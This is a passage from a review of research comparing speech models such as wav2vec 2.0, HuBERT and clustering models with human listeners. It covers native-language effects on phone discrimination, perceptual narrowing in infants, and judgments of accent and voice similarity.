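The evidence for a general link between a recogniser's accuracy and how well it predicts listeners' confusions is weak. Only two effects were tested, and the neural systems did better on one of them. That effect depends on duration, which hidden Markov models are known to handle poorly, so the result may reflect that weakness rather than the difference in overall accuracy. For /r/ and /l/, accuracy seems to have mattered little. The hidden Markov system trained on spontaneous English got nearly two-thirds of words wrong and still showed the expected advantage over the Japanese-trained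 systems.

The comparison with people was also qualitative. The researchers checked whether each difference between recognisers went in the direction reported for listeners, but not whether it was the right size. People and recognisers did not judge the same recordings. A system could pass both tests and still rank most other contrasts in the wrong order.

Studies comparing models with listeners' responses to the same recordings suggest that a model's accuracy on the task it was trained for is an unreliable guide to its agreement with people, as it was for image classifiers. In Millet and Dunbar's *Perceptimatic* (2020), one model sorted short slices of sound into clusters without using transcripts, and a second built on it to reduce differences between speakers. The second was better at discriminating phones but worse at predicting people's responses. The best predictor had learned to recognize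 phones in several languages, and the paper suggests that recognisers trained on one language may become too specialized in identifying phones. In *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models* (2020), the clustering model was again among the best predictors, along with three networks trained to classify parts of phones.

### Native categories against acoustic detail

The recognisers in the 2018 studies reduce each slice of sound to probabilities over native phones. *Predicting non-native speech perception using the Perceptual Assimilation Model* (Millet, Chitoran and Dunbar, 2022) tested whether those categories are needed to predict listeners' responses, or whether a detailed acoustic representation tuned to the native language works just as well. The study used 61 vowels from Brazilian Portuguese, German, Turkish, Estonian, French and English, forming 79 contrasts.

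In the ABX task, 81 French speakers and 80 American English speakers heard syllables that differed only in the vowel, with added noise to stop the task from being too easy. Separate groups of 68 French and 70 English speakers heard the vowels one at a time and chose the closest vowel in their own language. From these choices, the researchers calculated an overlap score for each contrast:

overlap(p, q) = Σ_i min(v_p[i], v_q[i])

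Here v_p[i] is the share of responses that matched foreign vowel p to native vowel i. Suppose English listeners match one vowel to "heed" 70% of the time and "hid" 30%, and another to "heed" 60% and "hid" 40%. The overlap is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9, so the two should be hard to tell apart. If they match a third vowel to "heed" 10% of the time and "food" 90%, its overlap with the first is 0.1. The score quantifies Best's theory without a cut-off for when a vowel belongs to a category.

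The main acoustic model was wav2vec 2.0, a neural network that learns from unlabelled recordings. The researchers used two copies of a version trained on 10,000 hours of speech in 23 languages, one trained further on transcribed French and the other on transcribed English. They also tested French and English versions of the clustering model from *Perceptimatic*. For each triplet, they measured how much closer X was to the correct answer than to the wrong one.

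In most comparisons, the overlap score predicted the difficulty of contrasts better than any acoustic model, though the French and English wav2vec models came fairly close. The gap was much larger for the native-language effect. For each contrast, the researchers subtracted the English speakers' accuracy from the French speakers' and did the same with each pair of predictions. The differences in overlap scores correlated with the human differences at 0.66, compared with 0.05 for both wav2vec and the clustering model.

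The wav2vec models therefore captured what makes vowels hard for both groups, but almost nothing about why a contrast is harder for one group than for the other. Combining the models with the overlap score predicted individual responses significantly better than either did alone, for both French and English speakers. If listeners relied only on native categories, the overlap score should have predicted their responses almost perfectly by itself. Millet and colleagues conclude that people use both native categories and finer acoustic detail.

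The overlap score has one advantage in this comparison, because it is based on people's responses to the same vowels, while the models had only recordings. It also requires a listening experiment to collect people's category choices. A recogniser might supply those choices instead. Schatz and colleagues describe a 2010 study in which hidden Markov models trained on Mandarin consonants classified English ones. The models mostly agreed with Mandarin speakers' choices but differed markedly on some fricatives, the hissing consonants such as "s" and "f".

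Wav2vec showed surprisingly little native-language effect after training on French or English transcripts, given how clearly the 2018 recognisers showed one. The difference may come from where the researchers took the representation. Schatz and his co-authors used the probabilities over native phones, whereas Millet and colleagues used the network's fifth layer, which had predicted listeners' responses best. A middle layer can keep acoustic differences that the final classification discards. Schatz and colleagues mention an English-trained network whose middle layer made the phones of Xitsonga, a southern African language, easier to discriminate than the raw acoustic input did. They suggest that either the type of network or the choice of layer could explain the contrast with their own results. None of these studies tested a middle layer and the phone probabilities from one network against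 the same listeners, so the explanation remains untested. The next section returns to models trained without transcripts, in larger experiments with French and English listeners.

### From single sounds to whole words

Listeners who confuse two phones may also confuse two words. When Japanese speakers hear "rock", for example, both "rock" and "lock" may come to mind. *A phonetic model of non-native spoken word processing* (Matusevych, Kamper and colleagues, 2021) models this confusion with a network that compresses a whole spoken word into 130 numbers. The network learned to reconstruct one recording of a word from another recording of the same word, without labels for the word's phones. Every word becomes a list of the same length, so the ABX comparison needs no time warping.

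The researchers simulated language learners by training networks on a mix of two languages, keeping the total amount of speech constant. On pairs such as "rock" and "lock", a network trained only on Japanese had an error rate of 25.5%. Replacing a tenth of the Japanese with English lowered it to 18.6%, and more English lowered it further. In a 1981 experiment, Japanese learners with little English were close to chance on these words, while highly proficient learners did nearly as well as native speakers. The networks show the same trend, but the one trained only on Japanese did far better than chance, so it underestimates how hard the contrast is for beginners.

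Learners also confuse words whose phones they can tell apart. For example, English speakers learning Russian sometimes confuse "moloko" (milk) with "molotok" (hammer). A common explanation is that learners store an imprecise record of which phones each word contains. Matusevych and colleagues tested whether a network without such a record would make similar errors. They trained it on different mixtures of Russian and English, then gave it pairs of Russian words that differed in one to four phones.

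Networks with less Russian in their training made more errors, and the disadvantage was largest for words that differed in only one phone. People learning Russian had shown both patterns in an earlier experiment. Difficult phones don't explain these patterns, because only one of the 29 contrasts in the one-phone pairs was missing from English, and removing it barely changed the results. Some of the learners' confusion could therefore come from how they perceive the sound of a whole word, even if they remember its phones accurately.

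The two tasks were quite different, however. The people heard a Russian word and decided whether an English word was a correct translation, while the network compared recordings and had no information about meaning. The researchers also used different words because they couldn't obtain the original list. They argue that both perception and imprecise memory should be considered, but their results can't show how much each contributes.

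The same approach can compare languages for which there are no listening tests. Abdullah, Zaitova and colleagues (2021), in *How Familiar Does That Sound?*, trained word networks on seven European languages and compared their representations of the same recordings. In two of the three types of network, the four Slavic languages formed their own group. For Russian words, the Bulgarian-trained network's representations were among the closest to the Russian-trained network's. This suggests that the networks might predict how well speakers of one language can understand a related one, but the study didn't include human judgments.

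## Do speech models trained without transcripts acquire native-language effects?

The 2018 recognisers learned from transcribed speech, but infants' perception adapts to their native language without transcripts, before they say their first word. At 6 to 8 months, infants learning American English and infants learning Japanese are about equally good at telling /r/ from /l/. By 10 to 12 months, the American infants are better at it.

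Infants generally become worse at discriminating foreign vowels by 6 to 8 months and foreign consonants by 10 to 12 months. Over the same period, they usually get better at discriminating native sounds. Psychologists call this change perceptual narrowing, and *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues, 2021) reviews the evidence for it. If a model trained only on recordings develops the same difficulty with foreign sounds, hearing a language may be enough to explain it.

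The usual explanation is that infants learn the phone categories of their language in the first year and then hear foreign sounds in terms of those categories. Feldman and colleagues point out that the standard tests don't require categories. In one common test, an infant hears the same kind of sound until it loses interest, and the experimenter checks whether it looks longer when a new sound plays. The infant only has to notice the change. Researchers who tested categorization more directly found that infants have very gradual boundaries between phones, which sharpen mostly between the ages of 3 and 7.

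Feldman and colleagues suggest instead that experience first changes the perceived distances between sounds, and that children learn categories later. Categories would be easier to learn by then, because an older child knows words such as "rock" and "lock" that show which differences matter. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that little evidence yet distinguishes the two accounts.

### A model with no phone categories

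Schatz, Feldman and colleagues (2021), in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories*, tested whether simple clustering could produce the /r/ and /l/ effect. They used the same kind of clustering model that had predicted listeners' responses well in the 2020 *Perceptimatic* studies. It describes each 10-millisecond slice of speech with 39 numbers and treats the slices as coming from a mixture of bell-shaped clusters. Training finds the number, positions and shapes of the clusters that make the recordings most probable. The model then represents a new slice x by the probability that it came from each cluster:

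p_k = π_k N_k(x) / Σ_j π_j N_j(x)

Here π_k is how common cluster k is, and N_k(x) is the height of its bell curve at x. As an invented example, suppose one number describes each slice, and it is 3 for an English /r/ and 5 for an /l/. If English speech produces two equally common clusters centred on 2 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, the English-trained model represents /r/ as (0.98, 0.02) and /l/ as (0.02, 0.98), which are far apart. If Japanese speech produces clusters centred on 4 and 12, the Japanese-trained model represents both sounds as almost exactly (1, 0) and barely distinguishes them.

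The researchers trained separate models on read and spontaneous speech in each language, using 9 to 20 hours of recordings per model. They tested the models with the same machine ABX task used for the 2018 recognisers. Of 1,295 contrasts in English and Japanese, 81.7% were easier for the model trained on the matching language. The Japanese-trained models made many more errors on /r/ and /l/ than the English-trained ones, but showed no comparable deficit on the control consonants. The difference appeared reliably after one hour of training speech and grew with more speech, much as it grows with age in infants.

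The clusters did not correspond to phones. Each model had at least ten times as many clusters as its language has phonemes (the sounds that distinguish its words). On average, a cluster stayed the most probable for only about a quarter of a phoneme's length. When one speaker said the same word ten times, the model typically used two clusters for the middle of the word's central phone, and with ten speakers it used three. A recogniser trained on transcripts reliably assigned one speaker's repetitions to a single category.

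Earlier models had failed to find phone categories by clustering realistic speech, and many researchers took this as evidence against clustering as a theory of infant learning. Schatz and colleagues argue that it may have been a mistake to expect clustering to produce phone categories. Their model shows that infants' perception could narrow without their learning phones, but it isn't evidence that this happens. The model learned from adult speech recorded with good microphones, and the comparison with infants was qualitative and mainly concerned one contrast.

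### How CPC, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn

Most later studies use self-supervised neural networks, which learn by solving puzzles made from the recordings themselves.

Contrastive predictive coding (CPC) processes a recording from beginning to end. At each moment, it uses the sound so far to pick out the next few slices from among slices taken at random from elsewhere. The network gives each candidate a score s, and training minimizes

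−log(e^s_true / Σ_i e^s_i)

This is the softmax from the odd-one-out task, applied to slices of sound. If the true slice scores 2 and three false ones each score 0, the network gives the true slice a probability of 0.71. Training raises that probability.

Wav2vec 2.0 is also trained to choose among candidates, but it can use the sound before and after the slice it is predicting. Training hides parts of the recording, and for each hidden slice the network must pick the right entry from a learned dictionary of sound units. The wrong candidates come from other hidden parts of the same recording.

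HuBERT has almost the same architecture and also fills in hidden parts, but it predicts a label for each slice. A simple clustering algorithm makes the first labels from acoustic features. After a round of training, the researchers cluster the outputs of a middle layer to make better labels, then train a new network from scratch to predict those.

Networks trained on these puzzles learn a great deal about phones. In *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0 on 960 hours of English and tested how well a small classifier could identify 38 phones from the models' representations. On a scale from 0 to 1, the classifier's score on the best layer rose from about 0.18 early in training to 0.76 for HuBERT and 0.83 for wav2vec 2.0.

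The layer that best identified phones was the fifth in HuBERT's first round and the ninth in its second, after the same number of training steps. Only the labels had changed, so they must have caused the shift. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) likewise found that HuBERT's improved labels affected where and when linguistic structure appeared in models trained on Dutch. Neither study compared the networks with listeners, so neither shows whether the phone information is specific to the training language in the way human perception is.

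### A test on 662 contrasts

Millet and Dunbar tested this with five listening experiments from the Perceptimatic collection. The experiments cover 662 phone contrasts from French, English, Brazilian Portuguese, Turkish, Estonian and German, in 4,231 ABX triplets. The listeners were 259 French speakers and 280 English speakers, each of whom heard only some of the triplets.

The researchers trained each kind of network once on 600 hours of French and once on 600 hours of English. They also trained DeepSpeech, a neural speech recogniser, to transcribe the same recordings into phones. The baseline was 13 standard acoustic measurements, the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which describe the spectrum of each slice of audio and require no training.

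For each triplet they computed

∆ = d(other, X) − d(target, X)

where the target is the recording that matches X and d is the distance after time warping. If X is 0.30 from the target and 0.45 from the other recording, ∆ is 0.15. A positive ∆ means the model is right, and a larger one means that the choice should be easier.

Millet and Dunbar compared ∆ with people's responses at two levels. For single stimuli, they used ∆ to predict whether each response would be correct, controlling for the listener, the order of the recordings and other incidental factors. For contrasts, they averaged ∆ over all the triplets for each pair of phones and correlated these averages with listeners' average accuracy.

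A model can do well at one level and badly at the other, as in this invented example:

| Triplet | People's accuracy | Model's ∆ |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast 1, clear recordings | 90% | 0.30 |
| Contrast 1, unclear recordings | 70% | 0.10 |
| Contrast 2, clear recordings | 80% | 0.35 |
| Contrast 2, unclear recordings | 60% | 0.15 |

Across the four triplets, the rank correlation is 0.6, because the model detects which recordings are unclear. But people find contrast 1 easier on average (80% against 70%), while the model's averages are in the opposite order (0.20 against 0.25).

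The self-supervised networks generally predicted people's responses to single stimuli about as well as DeepSpeech did, and wav2vec 2.0 did slightly better than DeepSpeech for French listeners. For contrasts between phones, DeepSpeech was the best predictor, and all three self-supervised networks did worse than the untrained MFCCs. The self-supervised networks therefore captured what makes a particular recording hard to judge but missed much of what makes a pair of phones hard in general. They beat the MFCCs on one subset of the data, vowels from several languages, but still did worse than DeepSpeech.

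On English extracts from audiobooks, wav2vec 2.0 chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 80% for English listeners and 77% for the MFCCs, so poor discrimination doesn't explain why it predicted listeners less well than the MFCCs did. Models with larger training sets (versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT trained on 960 hours of English, and a wav2vec 2.0 trained on 4,500 hours of French) predicted listeners slightly better, but still did worse than the MFCCs for contrasts.

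As in the vowel study from the previous section, Millet and Dunbar measured the native-language effect by correlating the differences between the French- and English-trained versions of each network with the differences between the two groups of listeners. They first put the two versions' ∆ values on the same scale.

Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT showed almost no native-language effect. CPC showed a small one, similar to DeepSpeech's across the whole collection, but DeepSpeech did far better on the vowels chosen to separate French from English listeners. Millet and Dunbar suggest that wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT learn much the same speech space whatever the training language.

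The space is specific to speech, however. The researchers also trained the networks on 595 hours of animal sounds, music and other audio without human voices. These versions predicted listeners less well than either the speech-trained versions or the MFCCs.

### Phones and spelling

DeepSpeech's success seems to contradict *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models*, in which it predicted the responses of 91 American listeners worse than MFCCs did. In that study, DeepSpeech was much more specialized in English than the listeners. The listeners' accuracy fell from 79.5% on English sounds to 76.7% on French ones, while DeepSpeech's fell from 89.5% to 80.2%.

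The main difference is probably in what DeepSpeech was trained to output, which was ordinary spelling in the 2020 version and phones in the 2022 version. Millet and Dunbar checked this by training DeepSpeech both ways, and the version trained on phones matched listeners better. English spelling doesn't map neatly to sound, since "c" stands for different phones in "cat" and "city", while "f" and "ph" stand for the same one. A network trained to predict letters may therefore learn distinctions that don't matter to listeners.

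The 2020 version was also trained on more speech. Millet and Dunbar suggest that a recogniser with a very large training set may become sensitive to acoustic details that people don't use, but they didn't test this for DeepSpeech.

### A native advantage on the wrong contrasts

An average over hundreds of contrasts could hide language effects on a few of them. *Self-supervised speech representations display some human-like cross-linguistic perceptual abilities* (Rodriguez, Sreepada and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks at specific Hindi consonants. Hindi has eight consonants where English has /t/ and /d/. They differ in place (whether the tongue touches the teeth or curls back), voicing (whether the vocal folds vibrate) and aspiration (the puff of air that follows the "t" in "top" but not in "stop"). English speakers hear differences in aspiration more easily than differences in place or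 voicing.

The researchers compared a wav2vec 2.0 model trained on English with one trained on Hindi. They averaged each model's representation of a phone over the phone's duration and fitted a classifier to identify the phone from that average. Both models showed a native advantage, since accuracy on Hindi was 10% higher with the Hindi-trained model than with the English-trained one, and accuracy on English was 3% higher with the English-trained model.

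The advantage did not appear on the contrasts that separate Hindi from English listeners. When the classifier only had to choose between two consonants, both models did well on place and voicing, whichever language they were trained on. The Hindi-trained model was 25% more accurate on aspiration, where the English-trained model did worst even though English speakers find that difference easiest.

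Two features of the design make the comparison with people less direct. The Hindi-trained model started from the English-trained one, so it was in effect bilingual, which could have reduced the differences between them. The classifier was also trained on labelled Hindi phones, unlike an English speaker hearing Hindi for the first time, and could weight a small difference in the representation heavily. An ABX test, which uses only distances, might have shown the English-trained model having more trouble with place of articulation. But neither feature explains why the English-trained model had so much trouble with aspiration.

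Gubian, Krehan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information*, found a similar overall advantage in more languages. They fitted classifiers to wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English, French, Mandarin and Vietnamese, and tested how well these identified phones in those languages and Thai. They did the same for tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish words, in Mandarin, Vietnamese and Thai.

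In every layer-by-layer comparison, accuracy for phones and tones rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and fell near the end, regardless of the model's training language. Models did better on their own training language only from about the fourth to sixth layer onward, and usually by a small margin. The advantage was largest for the Vietnamese model, which was trained on 13,000 hours of speech, compared with 960 for the English model, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference between languages.

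### Learning a second language later

Native-language effects in people also depend on age. People who start a second language late usually keep a foreign accent, while children who stop hearing their first language early can forget it. Koga, Kando and Miyao (2025), in *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?*, tested whether HuBERT shows similar effects. They trained it on recordings of parents talking to young children, first in one language and then in another. The first stage lasted between 5,000 and 120,000 training steps, and the second always lasted 120,000.

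More training in Japanese or French before English generally raised HuBERT's accuracy on English ABX triplets or left it unchanged. If HuBERT learned like people, that training should have made its English worse. When English came first, models with more English training tended to lose more of it when they switched completely to the other language, whereas judging by people's behaviour, longer exposure should protect against forgetting. Models that switched early improved at English while training on French or Japanese.

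The first language still had some influence. Every model that learned English second did worse than a model trained only on English with the same number of English steps. Models that started with French usually did better than those that started with Japanese, even though the researchers had less French speech. They suggest this is because French sounds more like English.

Koga and colleagues conclude that statistical learning alone doesn't inevitably produce a critical period, and that innate mechanisms may be needed to explain it. The experiment supports the first conclusion better than the second. It tested one training method, with two runs per condition, and they note that their extra round of HuBERT training may have limited the results. A different network might become less flexible as it learns, even without a built-in innate timing mechanism.

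### Changing only the training objective

CPC differs from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT in size, architecture and training objective, so Millet and Dunbar's results can't show why it had a stronger native-language effect. Yoo (2026), in *The Learning Objective Governs Perceptual Narrowing*, varied the objective while keeping the network and data the same. The small network had four layers and about 7 million parameters, and each run used 11 hours of English spoken to children.

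In one objective, reconstruction, the network fills in hidden slices of the sound's spectrum. In the other, prediction, it picks the true next slice from among false ones, as in a simplified version of CPC. Yoo trained ten networks on each objective, each from a different random seed (the number that sets a network's initial weights), and tested them on English and Mandarin. The table gives first-layer ABX accuracy from a smaller analysis with three seeds.

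| Representation | English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Raw spectrum, no network | 73.3% | 73.1% |
| After reconstruction training | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| After prediction training | 74.2% | 75.8% |

The reconstruction objective made foreign sounds harder to tell apart than they were in the raw input, while the prediction objective made them easier to tell apart. Across all ten seeds, the objectives' effects on Mandarin differed by 5.1 percentage points in the first layer, and prediction did better in every layer. The decline under reconstruction was clear only in the first two layers, so a study that tested only the last layer would have missed it.

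Most of the decline in Mandarin was not an effect of the native language, even though it resembled perceptual narrowing in being larger for contrasts that English lacks (4.6 points) than for those it shares (1.4 points). Networks that Yoo trained on Mandarin with the reconstruction objective also got worse at Mandarin, by 4.7 points. Across English, French and Mandarin, training on the matching language gave an advantage of only 2.2 points. Reconstruction seems to damage Mandarin contrasts whichever language the network is trained on, and training on another language makes the damage somewhat worse.

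Reconstruction training on read English lowered Mandarin accuracy 3.6 times as much as training on speech to children did. The two kinds of speech came from different collections, so recording conditions may partly explain the difference. Koga and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which CPC similarly became worse at foreign sounds after training on clean speech but not after training on noisy recordings of speech to children. This complicates the comparison with infants, who hear the noisy kind.

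Studies with few training runs can easily miss some of these effects. Yoo repeated the analysis for all 120 ways of choosing three of the ten seeds. Every set of three showed the difference between the objectives, 84% showed the decline in Mandarin under reconstruction, and 70% showed that prediction training leaves the networks better at Mandarin than at English. Rodriguez and colleagues and Gubian and colleagues each used only one model per language, so chance in training could partly explain the smaller differences they found.

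The study doesn't explain why wav2vec 2.0 showed so little native-language effect. Yoo treats reconstruction as similar to wav2vec 2.0's objective because both fill in hidden sound. But wav2vec 2.0 chooses among candidates rather than reproducing the spectrum, which in that respect makes it closer to Yoo's prediction objective. It also learns from far more speech.

Neither objective reproduced the full infant pattern, in which native sounds become easier to tell apart and foreign ones harder. Yoo tried six other configurations, mostly with a single seed, and in each one the results for both languages moved in the same direction. Yoo attributes this to the two languages sharing one representation, so an objective that sharpens or blurs it affects both. To produce the infant pattern, training would need some signal about which differences matter in the native language.

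### Common ground

Most of these results are compatible if we distinguish a native advantage from a human-like native-language effect. A model has a native advantage if it discriminates sounds better in its training language. To have a human-like effect, it must also differ from a model trained on another language in the way that native listeners of the two languages differ, on the same contrasts and in the same direction. Self-supervised models often have a native advantage, usually a small one, but rarely a human-like effect.

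A model's success on one famous contrast is weak evidence about how it will do on others. The clustering model had an advantage on four-fifths of the English and Japanese contrasts and reproduced the confusion of /r/ and /l/. But in the vowel study from the previous section, a similar model captured almost none of the difference between French and English listeners.

The choice of layer may explain some of the remaining disagreement. Millet and Dunbar used wav2vec 2.0's fifth layer, close to where Gubian and colleagues saw the native advantage begin. A later layer might have shown a larger effect, but not necessarily a more human-like one, because Rodriguez and colleagues found the misplaced difficulty with aspiration in the seventh layer.

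Training on phone labels strengthens the native-language effect more consistently. DeepSpeech had the clearest effect on the vowels chosen to separate French and English listeners, and in the 2021 study a recogniser trained on transcripts had a larger gap between English and Japanese than the clustering model. Infants have no phone labels, but they might get similar information from words, since "rock" and "lock" mean different things. Yoo's results give this idea little support so far, because when the networks also learned to tell English words apart, they improved more on Mandarin (5.6 points) than on English (3.7 points).

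## Do speech representations predict how similar accents and voices sound?

People also compare stretches of speech much longer than the syllables in an ABX test. They can hear how different someone's English sounds from a native speaker's, or that two voices on the phone sound very similar. Researchers have compared networks with both kinds of judgment, and a network that predicts one well can predict the other poorly.

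### Distance from native speech

Linguists traditionally compare pronunciations by writing them in phonetic symbols and counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Transcription is slow, and transcribers don't always agree. In *Neural Representations for Modeling Variation in Speech*, Bartelds, de Vries and colleagues (2022) tested whether self-supervised networks could replace transcription.

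The researchers used recordings of 280 people, who had 99 different native languages, reading the same 69-word English paragraph. Over 1,100 Americans had rated the accents from 1 (very foreign) to 7 (native). For each speaker, the researchers took the output of one network layer, split it into words, and used time warping to measure each word's distance from the same word spoken by 115 native speakers. They averaged these distances over all words and native speakers to get that speaker's distance from native English. They did the same for 62 Dutch people reading the first two sentences, whom other Americans had rated on a five-point scale.

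The correlations with the ratings are negative because speakers further from native speech get lower ratings.

| Measure | 99 native languages | Dutch speakers |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0, trained further on transcribed English | −0.87 | −0.71 |
| wav2vec 2.0 | −0.85 | −0.70 |
| XLSR (wav2vec 2.0 for 53 languages) | −0.81 | −0.47 |
| XLSR, trained further on transcribed English | −0.81 | −0.63 |
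| vq-wav2vec | −0.78 | −0.67 |
| Phonetic transcription | −0.77 | −0.70 |
| MFCCs | −0.71 | −0.34 |
| wav2vec, the original version | −0.69 | −0.25 |
| DeCoAR | −0.62 | −0.40 |

The best network did significantly better than every other measure on the larger set, but no better than transcription on the Dutch speakers, whose accents are more alike.

The researchers chose each network's layer using a quarter of the larger set and half of the Dutch set. For the best network, they chose layer 10 for the larger set and layer 9 for the Dutch set. On the larger set, layers 8 to 11 did about equally well, and the final layer did worse.

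Transcription alone explained 60% of the variation in the larger set's ratings, the best network explained 76%, and all the measures together explained 77%. The network thus captured nearly everything useful in the transcriptions, along with much that they lacked, part of which may be timing and intonation. In a small test with the word "living", distances were measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The network's average distance from a normal pronunciation was 0.18 for another normal one, 0.61 for one with rising intonation and 0.91 for one with a longer first syllable. Changing the microphone gave only 0.29. With MFCCs, changing the microphone gave 0.88, almost as much as changing the intonation.

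The time-warping alignment also shows where one speaker is slower than another. *Self-supervised Speech Comparison for L2 Phone, Rhythm, and Intonation Scoring* (2026) uses this to score learners' rhythm, and the scores match human ratings almost as well as the raters match one another.

For Norwegian dialects, transcriptions still predicted human ratings better than the networks did. Pupils from 15 areas rated how much 15 speakers, one from each area, differed from their own dialect. Transcription distances correlated with these ratings at 0.66, distances from two wav2vec 2.0 networks at 0.49 and MFCC distances at 0.22. Neither network was trained on Norwegian, and Bartelds and colleagues expect that one trained on it would do better. The networks may also have done worse because each dialect had only one speaker, so differences between voices could affect their distances, while transcriptions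 leave those differences out. In the English test, averaging over 115 native speakers would have reduced this problem.

These methods also require everyone to say the same words. *A Native-Reference Phone-Class Geometry for Second-Language Pronunciation Analysis* (Raissi, Phan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by comparing a learner's average representation of each phone, in its context, with the native average. For unscripted speech, the distances correlated with ratings of overall proficiency at −0.53. However, the number of words a learner said correlated with those ratings at 0.57, so it isn't clear how much of the result is due to pronunciation. When Japanese learners read set sentences and were rated only on pronunciation, the correlation was −0.34, compared with −0.50 for time warping against matched native recordings.

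### Understanding accented speech

A strong accent isn't always hard to understand. *Non-native listener perceptual similarity ratings as a measure of L2 speech production* warns that accent ratings reflect how hard the speech feels to follow more than how much of it listeners understand, and that raters' experience and social biases affect the ratings. *A perceptual similarity space for speech based on self-supervised speech representations* (Chernyak, Bradlow and colleagues, 2024) therefore looks at how accurately listeners recognized what people said.

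In one study, researchers treated a self-supervised network's vectors for a sentence as a path through a "perceptual similarity space". They used time warping to measure the distance between two speakers' paths for the same sentence. This method doesn't require choosing acoustic features in advance or marking where each phone begins. Native English speakers were closer together in this space than second-language speakers. The further a second-language speaker was from the native speakers, the less accurately native listeners recognized their speech.

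*Predicting relative intelligibility from inter-talker distances in a perceptual similarity space* (Kim, Chernyak and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with 114 second-language and 25 native speakers. Ten listeners per speaker transcribed 120 sentences in noise. Distance from native speech predicted which second-language speakers were easier to understand, even after accounting for a set of traditional acoustic measurements. It also explained some of the differences in intelligibility among native speakers.

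Some judgments of accent may depend on knowledge that isn't in the recording. In *Quantifying perceptual similarity of connected speech*, Kim, Zeng and colleagues compared HuBERT's distances with how listeners grouped 20 American men from four regions by how they sounded. For one sentence, native listeners separated the regions much more sharply than HuBERT did, while second-language listeners separated them about as much as HuBERT. The researchers suggest that native listeners also use what they know about regional accents. The evidence is thin because there were only two sentences, and for the other one HuBERT separated the regions more sharply than the second-language listeners did.

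### Getting used to an accent

Listeners understand an unfamiliar accent better after a few minutes of hearing it, and the improvement sometimes carries over to other speakers. In *Latent speech representations learned through self-supervised learning predict listeners’ generalization of adaptation*, Jin, Zhu and Jaeger (2025) asked whether it carries over more when the speakers pronounce words similarly.

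One reanalysis used an experiment in which 320 native English speakers transcribed 80 recordings, then 16 test sentences from a Mandarin-accented speaker. The 80 recordings came from five native speakers, five other accented speakers, one other accented speaker, or the test speaker, depending on the group.

The researchers used a HuBERT model with further training on transcribed speech. They compressed its vectors to three dimensions and used time warping to compare how the earlier speakers and the test speaker pronounced each test word. Following the exponential form that Shepard proposed, they converted distance into similarity:

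similarity = e^(−D/n)

Here D is the total distance along the alignment and n is its number of steps.

People transcribed a word correctly more often when the speakers they had heard earlier pronounced it similarly to the test speaker. This held even after the researchers accounted for which group each person was in. Similarity measured in HuBERT's final layer predicted the responses better than similarity measured in an early layer. But similarity didn't explain all the differences between groups, since people who had first heard only native speakers did worse than it predicted.

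No test word appeared in the first 80 recordings, so the analysis assumes that listeners can work out how a speaker would say a word they haven't heard from that speaker. There is also evidence against the theory. In *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, Bradlow, Bassard and Paller (2023) trained listeners on one of four accented speakers and tested them on the same speaker or another. Listeners who heard the same speaker in both parts did not consistently do better. Jin and colleagues object that the acoustic features in that study, such as pitch and speech rate, don't capture how a speaker pronounces the sounds of English. But a better measure wouldn't explain this result, because under any sensible measure a speaker is most similar to himself. For some pairs of speakers, adaptation also carried over better in one direction than the other, which a symmetric distance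 can't predict.

### Which networks match judgments of voices?

A listener's native language affects how similar voices sound much less than it affects how similar phones sound. Perrachione, Furbeck and Thurston (2019) had English-speaking and Mandarin-speaking listeners rate the dissimilarity of voices in both languages. The two groups' ratings were always highly correlated, and so were ratings of normal speech and speech played backwards.

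In *Do speech foundation models perceive speaker similarity as humans do?*, Kishi, Yagi and colleagues (2026) tested 43 networks on similarity ratings of 100 speakers from a Japanese collection and 52 women from an English one. Listeners had rated every same-sex pair from −3 (very dissimilar) to +3 (very similar). The researchers averaged each network's vectors over ten recordings of each speaker, which removes the order of the sounds, and compared the speakers' averages using cosine similarity.

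WavLM, a self-supervised network related to HuBERT, matched people's similarity ratings well in most of its layers, while the speech generator Qwen3-TTS matched them poorly. In many networks, agreement with the ratings fell in the deeper layers. Further training on transcripts made this decline steeper in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, probably because it trains the deeper layers to represent what the speaker is saying. Agreement was much more even across the layers of a version of WavLM trained further to represent speakers. Representations from encoders, which process incoming sound, matched the ratings much better than those from decoders, which produce output. The best layers of larger networks matched the ratings slightly less well than the best layers of smaller ones.

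*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) measured the agreement on a larger scale, using 124,876 human judgments of whether two recordings came from the same person. The recordings included real speech from 100 public figures, AI clones of their voices, and blends of two voices. Six of the eleven networks tested had been trained to recognize speakers. Four of these were trained with a margin, an extra requirement that pushes the representations of different speakers further apart. The table gives each group's correlations with people's judgments, using rank correlations for the pairs of different speakers.

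| Networks | All pairs | Different speakers only |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker recognition, with a margin (4) | 0.62 to 0.65 | 0.34 to 0.39 |
| Speaker recognition, no margin (2) | 0.60 and 0.66 | 0.48 and 0.54 |
| Self-supervised (4) | 0.46 to 0.51 | 0.36 to 0.39 |
| Whisper, a speech recogniser | 0.23 | 0.13 |

The best network explained 61% of the variation that any model could explain, given how much listeners disagreed. The self-supervised networks did best at one of their first two layers. At the last layer, their correlations over all pairs were only 0.03 to 0.27.

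Whisper's low score seems to conflict with Kishi and colleagues' finding that networks trained with labels, including Whisper, matched voice ratings slightly better than self-supervised ones. The difference may come partly from scaling, because Kishi and colleagues put all of a network's features on the same scale before comparing voices, while Tang and Groh did not in their main analysis. When Tang and Groh fitted a weight to each feature, Whisper's R² rose from 0.05 to about 0.15, but the other networks' scores hardly changed.

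### Recognizing a speaker and judging similarity

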